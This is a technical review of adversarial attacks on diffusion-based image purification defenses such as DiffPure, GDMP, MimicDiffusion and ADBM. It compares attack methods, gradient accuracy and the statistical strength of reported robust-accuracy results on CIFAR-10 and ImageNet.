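| Attack | Average accuracy | Worst-of-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
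| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DMI | 45.64% | 25.20% |
| TMI | 45.04% | 25.20% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| DiffHammer without grafting | 39.02% | 21.49% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with PGD, because without grafting both attacks compute ten full gradients per step. In that comparison, DiffHammer lowered average accuracy by almost 14 points more than PGD and worst-of-10 accuracy by almost ten points more. With grafting, it used less compute than PGD and still lowered average accuracy by about ten points more. It also came close to its final result within about 20 iterations. The gain was larger on ImageNette, where average accuracy was 54.30% under PGD and 38.36% under DiffHammer.

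Selection may not explain all of DiffHammer's improvement over PGD. DMI and TMI don't select purifications, yet they reduced average accuracy relative to PGD by about three quarters as much as DiffHammer did. Selection also had almost no effect without the purifier's gradient. When Wang and colleagues weighted the purifications but applied the classifier's gradient directly to the input, as BPDA does, average accuracy was 69.98%, less than a percentage point below ordinary BPDA.

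DiffHammer's advantage over PGD disappeared when the classifier used with DiffPure was adversarially trained. For one such network, average accuracy was 53.65% under DiffHammer and 53.30% under PGD. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training reducing the conflict between the gradients of different purifications.

The fault that Kassis and colleagues found in DiffHammer's gradient code complicates all these comparisons. PGD may have done badly because its gradients were wrong, not because it averaged them. One of Wang and colleagues' own results suggests this. Adjoint gradients left average accuracy at 58.61%, only six points higher than PGD did with Wang and colleagues' supposedly accurate gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests, the corresponding gap between adjoint and surrogate gradients was almost 28 points.

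### A comparison with the same gradients

Kassis and colleagues removed this complication by running all three attacks with DiffGrad. The plain attack is the AutoAttack run that produced their worst-of-10 and majority-vote results for CIFAR-10, and the other two used the same settings.

| Attack on DiffPure | Worst-of-10 accuracy | Images left | Majority-vote accuracy | Images left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
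| Plain | 17.19% | 44 | 39.45% | 101 |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 40 | 39.45% | 101 |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 26 | 38.28% | 98 |

They dismiss the worst-of-10 differences as random variation and judge the attacks by the majority vote, where DiffHammer leads by three images. That lead is too small to show that DiffHammer is stronger, but the test was also too small to detect a modest advantage. If the samples were independent, a difference of 1.2 points would need about 14,000 images to reach two standard errors, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000.

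DiffHammer's lead under worst-of-10 scoring is harder to dismiss. The gap is seven points, or about 2.3 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. They probably aren't, since the attacks appear to have used the same 256 images. In that case, only the images on which the two attacks had different outcomes are informative. If there are m of them, the gap in standard errors is

18 / √m

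because DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the plain attack. The number m must lie between 18, if DiffHammer broke everything the plain attack did, and 70, if no image survived both attacks. The gap is therefore between 2.2 and 4.2 standard errors. Images that resist one attack usually tend to resist others too, which makes the lower end unlikely. Wang and colleagues had also found a similar gap of 8.4 points between PGD and DiffHammer on 512 images, although with faulty gradients.

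Kassis and colleagues apply a different standard to results that go against the special objectives. On GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising towards the input image, they call DiffHammer's performance significantly worse. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, DiffAttack did worse than the plain attack, and they take this as proof that DiffAttack is inferior. Neither difference has much stronger statistical support than the one they attribute to chance.

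| Comparison with the plain attack | Scoring | Change in accuracy | Standard errors, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffHammer on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 7.0 points lower | 2.3 |
| DiffHammer on GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 8.6 points higher | 2.4 |
| DiffAttack on DiffPure, ImageNet | Majority vote | 9.4 points higher | 2.2 |
| DiffAttack on DiffPure, ImageNet | Worst-of-8 | 3.9 points higher | 1.1 |

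In comparisons across several attacks, purifiers and scoring rules, one or two differences of this size could arise by chance. Kassis and colleagues give no error bars, citing the computation required. With twice as many images, a true seven-point gap would be about 3.3 standard errors. A list of the images that survived each attack would allow a paired test without new runs.

The two results for DiffHammer on DiffPure are also compatible. An attack that concentrates on a vulnerable subset of purifications should be good at causing at least one error in ten purifications, but it has no particular advantage under a majority vote unless that subset covers about half of all purifications.

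Kassis and colleagues also object to DiffHammer on theoretical grounds, arguing that an attack with correct gradients changes the whole distribution of purified images, so there is no fixed division into vulnerable and resistant purifications. This objection doesn't remove the gradient dilemma, because in the example with two groups, following the exact average gradient still leads to r = 0, where the attack fails.

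The evidence against the extra loss is stronger for DiffAttack. With exact gradients, DiffAttack tied with the plain attack on CIFAR-10 under vote scoring, succeeded on only four more images under worst-of-10 scoring, and did worse on ImageNet under both rules.

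## Retests of other diffusion purifiers

Some other purifiers built on diffusion or score models lost even more accuracy than DiffPure did when researchers attacked them with accurate gradients. The original evaluations of the older purifiers used BPDA or attacks that ignored the purifier. Later purifiers underwent stronger tests, mostly run by their own designers.

### ADP

Yoon, Hwang and Lee proposed ADP in 2021, a year before DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the image once and then follows the score for up to eight steps:

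x ← x + a · s(x)

Here a is the step size and s(x) is the score network's output. Unlike DiffPure, ADP adds no fresh noise during these steps. It purifies each image several times and combines the results into one prediction.

ADP's original evaluation used BPDA, although its eight steps are few enough for ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 66.91% accuracy under BPDA but 33.48% under PGD with exact gradients, almost the same as the 33.7% Croce and colleagues had found a year earlier. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, Lee and Kim measured 37.11% and Li and colleagues 37.65%. Results on diffusion purifiers rarely agree this closely across research groups. These probably do because ADP's gradient is easy to compute correctly.

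The ADP results may also help explain why AutoAttack did worse than PGD in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure. AutoAttack did worse against ADP too, leaving accuracy at 59.53%, 26 points higher than PGD did. Both attacks could use ADP's exact gradient, so gradient errors can't explain the gap. A more likely cause is AutoAttack's automatic step size, which can shrink too early when the loss is noisy. That would also fit Kassis and colleagues' success against DiffPure with ten steps of AutoAttack, since they averaged 128 purifications per step instead of 20, which makes the loss much less noisy.

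ADP still protects a third of the images, which is more than some purifiers do. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which predicts the clean colour of each pixel without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% when Lee and Kim used exact gradients.

### GDMP

Jinyi Wang and colleagues, who are not the group behind DiffHammer, proposed GDMP in 2022. It makes two changes to DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, it purifies each image four times in a row, with 36 noising steps and 36 denoising steps each time. It also steers the denoising towards the incoming image, so that the result keeps more of the original content. This steering, called guidance, subtracts the following term at each denoising step:

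k · ∇D(x_t, x_in,t)

D measures the distance between the image being denoised, x_t, and a noisy copy of the incoming image, x_in,t. The gradient is with respect to x_t, and k sets the strength of the guidance.

Under the usual noise schedule, each of GDMP's four 36-step rounds adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.32 for DiffPure. The four rounds together still add less noise variance than DiffPure does in one.

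The headline result was 90.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Kassis and colleagues, but the attack used to measure it targeted only the classifier, not the purifier. The table compares this result with later ones.

| Attack on GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Classifier | Scoring | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack that ignores the purifier | WideResNet-28-10 | Single purification | 90.06% |
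| BPDA, Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Single purification | 75.59% |
| PGD, surrogate gradient, Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Single purification | 24.06% |
| PGD, checkpointing, Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Single purification | 22.07% |
| AutoAttack, DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Single purification | 19.53% |
| AutoAttack, DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Majority of ten | 16.8% |
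| AutoAttack, DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Worst of ten | 7.03% |

Under single-purification scoring, the three attacks that differentiate through the purifier give results within five points of each other. In each group's tests, GDMP was at most about half as robust as DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues compare their 19.53% with 24.53% for the surrogate gradient, but the 24.53% is Lee and Kim's mean of 24.06% plus one standard deviation. The gap from the mean is 4.5 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

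With DiffAttack's extra loss, Kassis and colleagues got slightly lower scores for GDMP than those in the last two rows, 14.45% under the vote and 3.91% under worst-of-10. Increasing the vote to 128 purifications raised GDMP's majority-vote accuracy under the plain attack considerably, to 32.81%, still well below DiffPure's 47.72% with the same classifier.

GDMP did much better on ImageNet, where Kassis and colleagues tested it with the vision transformer DeiT-S. It scored 32.83% under a vote over eight purifications and 20.70% under worst-of-8. DiffPure scored 32.81% and 21.09%, so the two differed by at most one image out of 256. GDMP's ImageNet version purifies each image once instead of four times and uses a different distance for guidance, so it is hard to tell which change brought its scores level with DiffPure's.

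### Why guidance reduced robustness

Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 without guidance and with guidance based on two distance measures, mean squared error (MSE) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). MSE is the average squared difference between colour values, and SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
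| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| MSE | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The problem is that GDMP takes its guidance from the attacked image. With MSE, each step moves the image a small fraction u of the way back towards the noisy copy of the input:

x_t ← (1 − u) · x_t + u · x_in,t

The noisy copy still contains the attacker's change. Suppose the denoiser had already removed the change completely and u were 2%. If nothing else affected the change, 36 steps of guidance would restore 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%, of it. The same pull restores genuine detail, because a distance between two images can't separate that detail from the attack. Restoring the detail explains why guidance improves accuracy on clean images.

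This trade-off was not visible under BPDA, where all three versions scored between 74% and 76% and guidance seemed to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Under PGD, the version with the best clean accuracy scored almost 32 points lower than the version without guidance. It is surprising that BPDA was only slightly more effective against the guided versions, because guidance should make the purifier more like the identity function that BPDA assumes.

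### Missing derivatives and the fall of MimicDiffusion

Guidance also makes the purifier's gradient easy to get wrong. In GDMP, the input image x affects the output both through the noisy image that starts the denoising and through the guidance at every step. To account for the guidance, an attacker has to differentiate ∇D with respect to x, which requires a second derivative of D.

The squared distance gives a simple example. Ignoring the noise added to the incoming image,

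D = ‖x_t − x‖²
∇D = 2 · (x_t − x)

A small increase in a colour value of x lowers the corresponding entry of ∇D by twice as much, so the derivative is −2. But automatic differentiation software normally returns ∇D without recording how it depends on x. Unless the attacker changes this setting, the software treats ∇D as a constant and computes the derivative as 0.

Kassis and colleagues say that all earlier attacks on guided purifiers left out these derivatives, and that their DiffGrad code is the first to include them. They tested GDMP on one CIFAR-10 image and found that, at 36 noising steps, leaving them out caused an error with a norm more than 10,000 times that of the correct gradient. They concluded that the incomplete gradient was essentially meaningless.

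The measurement doesn't establish that. An error of this size means the incomplete gradient is roughly 10,000 times too long, but gradient length makes no difference to PGD. The angle between the two gradients, or the share of matching signs, would be more informative. GDMP's results also suggest that the missing derivatives matter less than Kassis and colleagues claim, because earlier attacks reduced GDMP to between 22% and 24% even if they did leave those derivatives out.

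Omitting the guidance derivatives matters far more for MimicDiffusion, which Song, Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. It aims to generate a new image with the same content, without giving the attacker's change a direct way into the result. Because the input affects the result only through the guidance, an attacker who leaves out the guidance derivatives gets a gradient of zero everywhere, and a PGD step leaves the image unchanged.

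Song and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 92.67% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 92.26% with a WideResNet-70-16. An attack that hardly changed the images could explain accuracy this high. Kassis and colleagues suspected that derivatives were missing, added them and ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 128 purifications both to compute each gradient and to score each image.

| Classifier | Originally reported | Majority vote of 128 | Worst of 128 |
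| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 25.78% | 2.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.26% | 27.73% | 4.3% |

The worst-of-128 scores exaggerate the effect of the better gradients, but accuracy fell by about 65 points even under the majority vote. The change in scoring rule alone is unlikely to have caused so large a drop, though testing the old gradients under the new scoring rules would have completely separated the effects of scoring and gradients.

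With the WideResNet-70-16 and a vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure scored 47.72%, GDMP 32.81% and MimicDiffusion 27.73%. DiffPure's lead over GDMP is about 3.5 standard errors. GDMP's five-point lead over MimicDiffusion could be chance, but there is no sign that relying entirely on guidance made MimicDiffusion more robust.

### The gradual noise schedule

After their retests, Lee and Kim proposed a new purifier and tested it with the attack they recommended. The purifier processes each image eight times in a row, adding more noise in later rounds. On CIFAR-10, the first four rounds use 30 noising steps each, the next two use 50 each and the last two use 125 each. Each round takes as many steps to remove the noise as to add it, and the defense combines ten complete runs into one prediction.

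They chose this design by experiment. In an ImageNet test with 200 noising steps per round, a second round raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% but lowered clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. On CIFAR-10, using less noise in the first few rounds helped further.

| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure | Gradual schedule | Best adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84% | 55.82% | 63.38% |
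| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.13% | 56.88% | 66.10% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 38.71% | 42.15% | 39.11% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 34.30% | 49.65% | 60.90% |

The CIFAR-10 baselines were trained without extra real images. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The schedule beat DiffPure in all four tests but beat adversarial training only on ImageNet.

This robustness takes a lot of computing time. One run on CIFAR-10 takes 470 denoising steps, so a prediction from ten runs needs 4,700 passes through the network, compared with 100 for DiffPure. Some of the gain probably comes from adding more noise, since the eight rounds add about four times as much noise variance as DiffPure. In a separate test of a single-round purifier with five denoising steps, Lee and Kim raised the number of noising steps from 100 to 200, and robust accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43%.

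The attack on this defense was also much more approximate than the attack on DiffPure. Lee and Kim couldn't backpropagate through 470 steps, so they tried six shorter surrogates on CIFAR-10 and reported the lowest score.

| Noising steps in each round of the surrogate | Total denoising steps | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 50, 125, 125 | 20 | 56.80% |
| 30, 50, 125 | 12 | 56.13% |
| 30, 50, 125 | 7 | 55.82% |
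| 125, 125 | 10 | 62.73% |
| 125 | 10 | 60.16% |
| 125 | 5 | 61.60% |

The best surrogate had seven denoising steps in three rounds, instead of 470 steps in eight rounds. The number of denoising steps made little difference, but including the early rounds with little noise lowered accuracy by three to seven points. No surrogate included all eight rounds, so a more faithful one might lower accuracy further. Checkpointing would make it possible to compute the exact gradient, but an attack with 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples would take about 1.9 million network runs per image, not counting the forward passes that checkpointing repeats. That is almost five times as many as Li and colleagues needed for DiffPure.

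Such a test matters most for the ImageNet result, the only one in which the schedule beat adversarial training. Lee and Kim used the surrogate design that had worked best on CIFAR-10 and ran only 20 iterations. DiffPure's 38.71% came from an equally short attack, and Kang and colleagues later reduced DiffPure to 28.13% with the same classifier, so the schedule's 42.15% is probably too high as well. Neither Kassis and colleagues nor Li and colleagues retested it in their main comparisons.

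Lee and Kim's other tests of the schedule show how much the older attacks would have overstated its robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.40% under BPDA, less than two points below clean accuracy, and 70.47% under AutoAttack, almost exactly what Nie and colleagues originally reported for DiffPure.

### Training the diffusion model on attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that learned only from clean images with Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to remove adversarial changes along with the noise. They call the result ADBM, for adversarial diffusion bridge model. During training, the network receives images of the form

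√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε + c_t · δ

c_t = α* · (1 − α_t) / (√α_t · (1 − α*))

Here x is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and δ is an adversarial change. The values of α at noise levels t and t* are α_t and α*. At t*, the image contains the whole adversarial change, scaled by √α* like the rest of the image. The change shrinks to zero as t approaches 0. The network learns to estimate the noise and the adversarial change together, so that subtracting its estimate recovers the clean image.

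Li and colleagues created the adversarial changes with three PGD steps against the purifier and classifier together, then updated only the purifier. To avoid averaging over many random runs, they held the noise and noise level constant within each training step. Fine-tuning took about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. ADBM also worked with classifiers other than the one used in training. Its drawback compared with DiffPure is that its purifier is trained on a particular kind of attack.

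ADBM was tested with the same attack that had been used on DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, ADBM had 47.7% robust accuracy and DiffPure had 42.2% when both denoised in five steps without adding noise. Accuracy on clean images was 91.9% for ADBM and 92.5% for DiffPure.

The gain looks smaller against other versions of DiffPure. The original 100-step version scored 45.83% under the same attack, less than two points below ADBM. When Li and colleagues raised t* from 0.1 to 0.13, the five-step version reached 47.85%, with 89.84% accuracy on clean images. At about equal robustness, ADBM was two points more accurate on clean images. ADBM might also become more robust with more noise, so the fairest comparison would test both purifiers across the same range of noise levels.

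A theorem in the paper bounds how far ADBM's output can be from the clean image. For a one-step purifier at t* = 0.1, the expected squared distance is at most about 12 times the training loss. The bound assumes that the loss is also low for the image under attack. An attacker who knows the finished purifier can look for changes to the image that make the loss high, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness against an adaptive attack.

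Liu and colleagues took a similar approach, and their fine-tuned model scored 62.11%, about six points higher than ordinary DiffPure. That gain is close to ADBM's, but the score isn't comparable with ADBM's 47.7% because Liu and colleagues used a much shorter attack. Kassis and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' test on ordinary DiffPure but didn't test the fine-tuned model or ADBM, so ADBM's 47.7% still comes from its designers' own attack.

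### Purify++ and a comparison under one attack

In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) kept DiffPure's basic procedure but changed the diffusion model, the numerical solver and the amount of randomness. Their diffusion model adds noise without fading the image. They argue that DiffPure's fading makes different images indistinguishable too quickly, and support this with a theorem about how soon two noisy values begin to overlap.

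This argument is mostly about how the two processes measure time. Dividing DiffPure's noisy image by √α gives

x + √((1 − α)/α) · ε

which is an unfaded image with a different amount of noise. At DiffPure's usual setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.34 after this division. A purifier without fading can produce exactly the same noisy image, up to scale, by stopping at that noise level. The new model may still denoise better, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

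To control the randomness, Zhang and colleagues introduce a number r between 0 and 1. Applied to DiffPure's equation, the change gives

dx = −½ β(t) [x + (1 + r²) s(x, t)] dt + r √β(t) dw

Setting r = 1 gives DiffPure, and setting r = 0 makes the denoising deterministic. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was 90.51% at r = 0, 93.36% at r = 0.75 and 92.98% at r = 1. Reducing the randomness to r = 0.75 improved on DiffPure by only 0.4 points.

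The comparison of solvers on CIFAR-10 produced robust accuracies between 88% and 89.4%. Using a more accurate solver changed the result by at most 0.15 points, although it made a large difference to the quality of images generated from pure noise. These accuracies are about twice what diffusion purifiers keep under strong attacks, so the attack had too little effect to show which solver is more robust.

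Li and colleagues ran the same long PGD attack on several purifiers, so their results are a better basis for comparison. They describe Purify++ as DiffPure with added Langevin dynamics, which are noisy steps along the score. Their table also includes ScoreOpt, another purifier by Zhang and colleagues, which changes the incoming image to make it more probable according to a diffusion model. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16.

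| Purifier | Clean images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| Purify++ | 92.18% | 43.75% |
| DiffPure, five steps | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| ADP | 87.93% | 37.65% |
| GDMP | 93.16% | 22.07% |
| ScoreOpt | 91.41% | 13.28% |

Purify++ scored 1.6 points higher than the five-step DiffPure and two points lower than the original 100-step version. With 512 test images, the standard error of each score is about two points, so there is no clear evidence that Purify++'s changes made DiffPure more robust. ADP, the oldest of the six, was more robust than both GDMP and ScoreOpt.

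## Tests under other limits and other kinds of perturbation

Nie and colleagues also made the broader claim that DiffPure works without any knowledge of the attack. Tests with other limits and other kinds of perturbation support part of this claim, but one attack without a pixel limit reduces DiffPure's accuracy almost to zero.

### Three kinds of attack in 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 classifiers against attacks within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, attacks within an ℓ2 limit of 1, and StAdv, which shifts pixels to bend the image slightly. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few colour values a lot or many values slightly.

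| Defense | Clean images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training for ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training for StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The first three networks each kept about half their accuracy against the attack they were trained on, and usually far less against the others. Perceptual adversarial training, which is designed for unforeseen attacks, gave more even but lower results. DiffPure had the highest score in every column, but led by only 1.1 points under StAdv.

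The comparison favours DiffPure because the attacks on it used adjoint gradients. If its 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell by as much as the results for other classifiers did in later tests, DiffPure would be about as accurate as the network trained for ℓ∞.

DiffPure also isn't quite independent of the attack. Its best purification time varies with the kind of attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the best time. For this comparison, however, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.125 throughout.

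### The ℓ2 result at a limit of 0.5

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ2 limit of 0.5. They used the same method that had cut its ℓ∞ accuracy to 46.84%, but found no corresponding drop.

| Classifier | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient (2022) | PGD, surrogate gradient (2023) | Best adversarially trained network, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58% | 79.45% | 78.80% |
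| WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60% | 82.97% | 82.32% |

The last column comes from Lee and Kim's comparison. With 512 images, each DiffPure score has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so DiffPure and adversarial training perform about equally well. In 2022, Nie and colleagues claimed at most a small advantage over adversarial training, when the best comparable networks scored 78.32% and 80.86%.

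Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with approximate gradients, so exact gradients might lower these scores. They did use exact gradients against ADP, and those results suggest that the drop would be modest. ADP's accuracy at the same ℓ2 limit was 73.32%, about 12 points below its accuracy on clean images. DiffPure also lost 12 points with the WideResNet-28-10.

### Why ℓ2 held up better

Much of the difference comes from the size of the limits. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change the ℓ∞ limit allows to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 2.3 levels out of 255.

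DiffPure's noise hides the ℓ2 change better than the ℓ∞ change because the ℓ2 change is shorter. Along the direction of the attacker's change, the ℓ2 change is only about four times the noise's standard deviation, even at the t* of 0.075 that Nie and colleagues used for ℓ2, compared with about ten times for the full ℓ∞ change.

If the length of a perturbation determines how well DiffPure works, DiffPure should do worse under a larger ℓ2 limit and better under a smaller ℓ∞ limit. Results from three groups, all for the WideResNet-70-16, fit this pattern.

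| Limit | Maximum length of an evenly spread change | DiffPure's accuracy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 82.97% | Lee and Kim |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.87 | 66.62% | Wang and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 1 | 1.00 | 60.8% | Li and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 42.2% | Li and colleagues |

Accuracy falls steadily as perturbations get longer, whichever type of limit applies. The table doesn't give a precise curve, because the groups used different attacks and different numbers of denoising steps. It shows little sign that DiffPure handles ℓ2 perturbations better than ℓ∞ perturbations of the same length.

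### Exact gradients under ℓ2 and ℓ1

Li and colleagues' 60.8% is ten points below the 70.9% that Nie and colleagues reported at an ℓ2 limit of 1. The two tests used different classifiers and values of t*, so better gradients may not explain the whole difference.

The true accuracy is probably even lower, because Li and colleagues' ℓ2 attack seems to have taken very small steps. PGD under an ℓ2 limit normally moves the image a fixed distance along each gradient. They set this distance to 0.005, so 200 steps cover a distance of 1 only if they all point the same way. The steps won't all do so against a randomized defense, so the attack may not have reached the limit unless it started near it. Under ℓ∞, five steps were enough to reach the limit.

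A comparison with AutoAttack supports the same conclusion. PGD with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy by 20 points more than AutoAttack did under ℓ∞, but by only three points more under ℓ2.

Li and colleagues also tested an ℓ1 limit of 12, which caps the sum of all changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few colour values. The table compares DiffPure and their fine-tuned purifier, ADBM, with the network that did best under ℓ∞ in their comparison.

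| Defense, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | ℓ1, 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 70.72% | 28.98% | 8.48% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 63.3% | 49.6% |

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure was 29 points behind under ℓ∞ but more than 30 points ahead under ℓ2 and ℓ1. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where an adversarially trained network scored 50.3% under ℓ∞, 23.8% under ℓ2 and 3.9% under ℓ1, while DiffPure scored 22.2%, 58.4% and 55.5%. Small attack steps alone cannot explain the size of DiffPure's ℓ2 lead on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-100 result is less certain, because the ℓ2 limit was 2 and the attack's 200 steps of 0.005 could cover at most half of that distance.

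This is good evidence that DiffPure's robustness is less specific to one limit than that of a network trained for ℓ∞. It doesn't show that DiffPure beats adversarial training in general, because all the adversarially trained networks in the comparison were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. ADBM was also trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, yet it improved on DiffPure under all three limits, so training a purifier on one kind of attack didn't make it worse against the others.

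### Bent and recoloured images

Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv attacks using exact gradients defeated diffusion purifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even under a majority vote. They give no accuracies to compare with the original 55.0%, but that figure was probably too high.

On ImageNet, the attack needed such large shifts that the damage was visible. When Kassis and colleagues changed the settings to preserve image quality, the attack stopped working. CIFAR-10 images are so small and blurry that the distortion remained hard to notice.

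Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure can't defend against changes to an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to them. Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100 included NCF, an attack that recolours parts of an image. Without using any information about the purifier, NCF reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 77.3% on clean images to 30.1%. Three other attacks of this sort, two of which use diffusion models to create the altered image, reduced it to between 38.4% and 71.9%. DiffPure still did better than the adversarially trained networks against those three, but an attacker who knew about the purifier could probably reduce its accuracy further.

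### The low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that replaces the pixel limit with a limit on visible difference. They adapted it from UnMarker, a watermark-removal method that two of them had developed. The attack makes low-frequency changes, which are smooth and extend over neighbouring pixels.

The attack adds a change δ to the image x, then passes the result through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The attack learns separate weights for each pixel, whereas an ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. Neighbours whose colours are very different from the pixel's get less weight, which preserves the edges of objects. On CIFAR-10, the chain has four filters, ranging from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels.

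The attack adjusts δ and the filter weights together to minimize

L(x′) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0)

Here x′ is the filtered image, and L is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, computed after purification. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal representations of them. The constant c is very large (100 million on CIFAR-10), so exceeding the LPIPS limit of 0.05 incurs a very large penalty, and the attack discards any result that does so.

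Kassis and colleagues argue that DiffPure's noise easily masks changes to individual pixels but not smooth ones. Smooth changes may also survive because denoising best preserves changes in the directions where the data vary most, as in the Gaussian example. Natural images vary mainly in smooth patterns, so a diffusion purifier is likely to preserve smooth changes as if they were part of the picture.

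The next table compares the attack with the same group's ℓ∞ attack, using majority votes over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier with DiffPure | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack | Low-frequency attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 32.81% | 0.00% |

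With the smaller WideResNet-28-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.73%. Replacing that classifier with an adversarially trained one lowered accuracy to 0.78%, or two images out of 256. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39% in all five of its tests.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results, which run from 71% to below 50%, because the low-frequency attack could make changes that the ℓ∞ attack couldn't. A smooth change can alter many colour values by far more than 8/255 and still stay within the LPIPS limit. The results also don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the looser limit. An attack with the same LPIPS limit but no filters would separate the two effects.

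They also don't show that purification is worse than adversarial training against such changes. The 0.78% is for both defenses together, and a fair comparison would need the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy without purification.

If people would overlook the changes, the results refute any general claim that DiffPure resists unseen attacks. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS limit from earlier work on perceptual similarity and publish sample images to support it. A test with human viewers would be stronger evidence, particularly for CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny.

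### A replication and a defense that may resist

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-28-10. A one-step purifier and a version of DiffPure with a different diffusion model both scored 0.0%. This agrees with Kassis and colleagues' result, since a defense with a true accuracy of 2.73% would fail on all 64 images about one time in six.

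Their own defense, TARO, repeatedly adjusts the image towards a combination of denoised versions from different noise levels. A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes kept 90.10% accuracy under the attack, compared with 85.41% for AAOpt, their earlier method with a similar model. Low-frequency images made to fool DiffPure hardly affected TARO, which kept 94.7% accuracy.

The 90.10% is only as reliable as the gradients used in the attack. An attacker has to differentiate through TARO's whole optimization loop, which is as easy to get wrong as differentiating through DiffPure's long denoising chain. In their main ℓ∞ tests, Wesego and Rooshenas used a one-step approximation to this gradient, and the basic version of TARO had 88.27% accuracy. When they ran AutoAttack through the full loop on 128 images, its accuracy was 71.09%. The variant that resisted the low-frequency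 attack was more robust to the full-loop attack, with 87.50% accuracy, compared with 86.91% under the approximation.

Another warning sign is that the basic version's accuracy was 69.21% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, 19 points lower than under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ attack was probably too weak. The ℓ∞ limit permits most ℓ2 changes of this size unless they are concentrated in a few colour values, so an effective ℓ∞ attack should have lowered accuracy at least about as much. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that the gap arises because ℓ2 changes are smoother and more widely spread, but the ℓ∞ limit also allows smooth changes.

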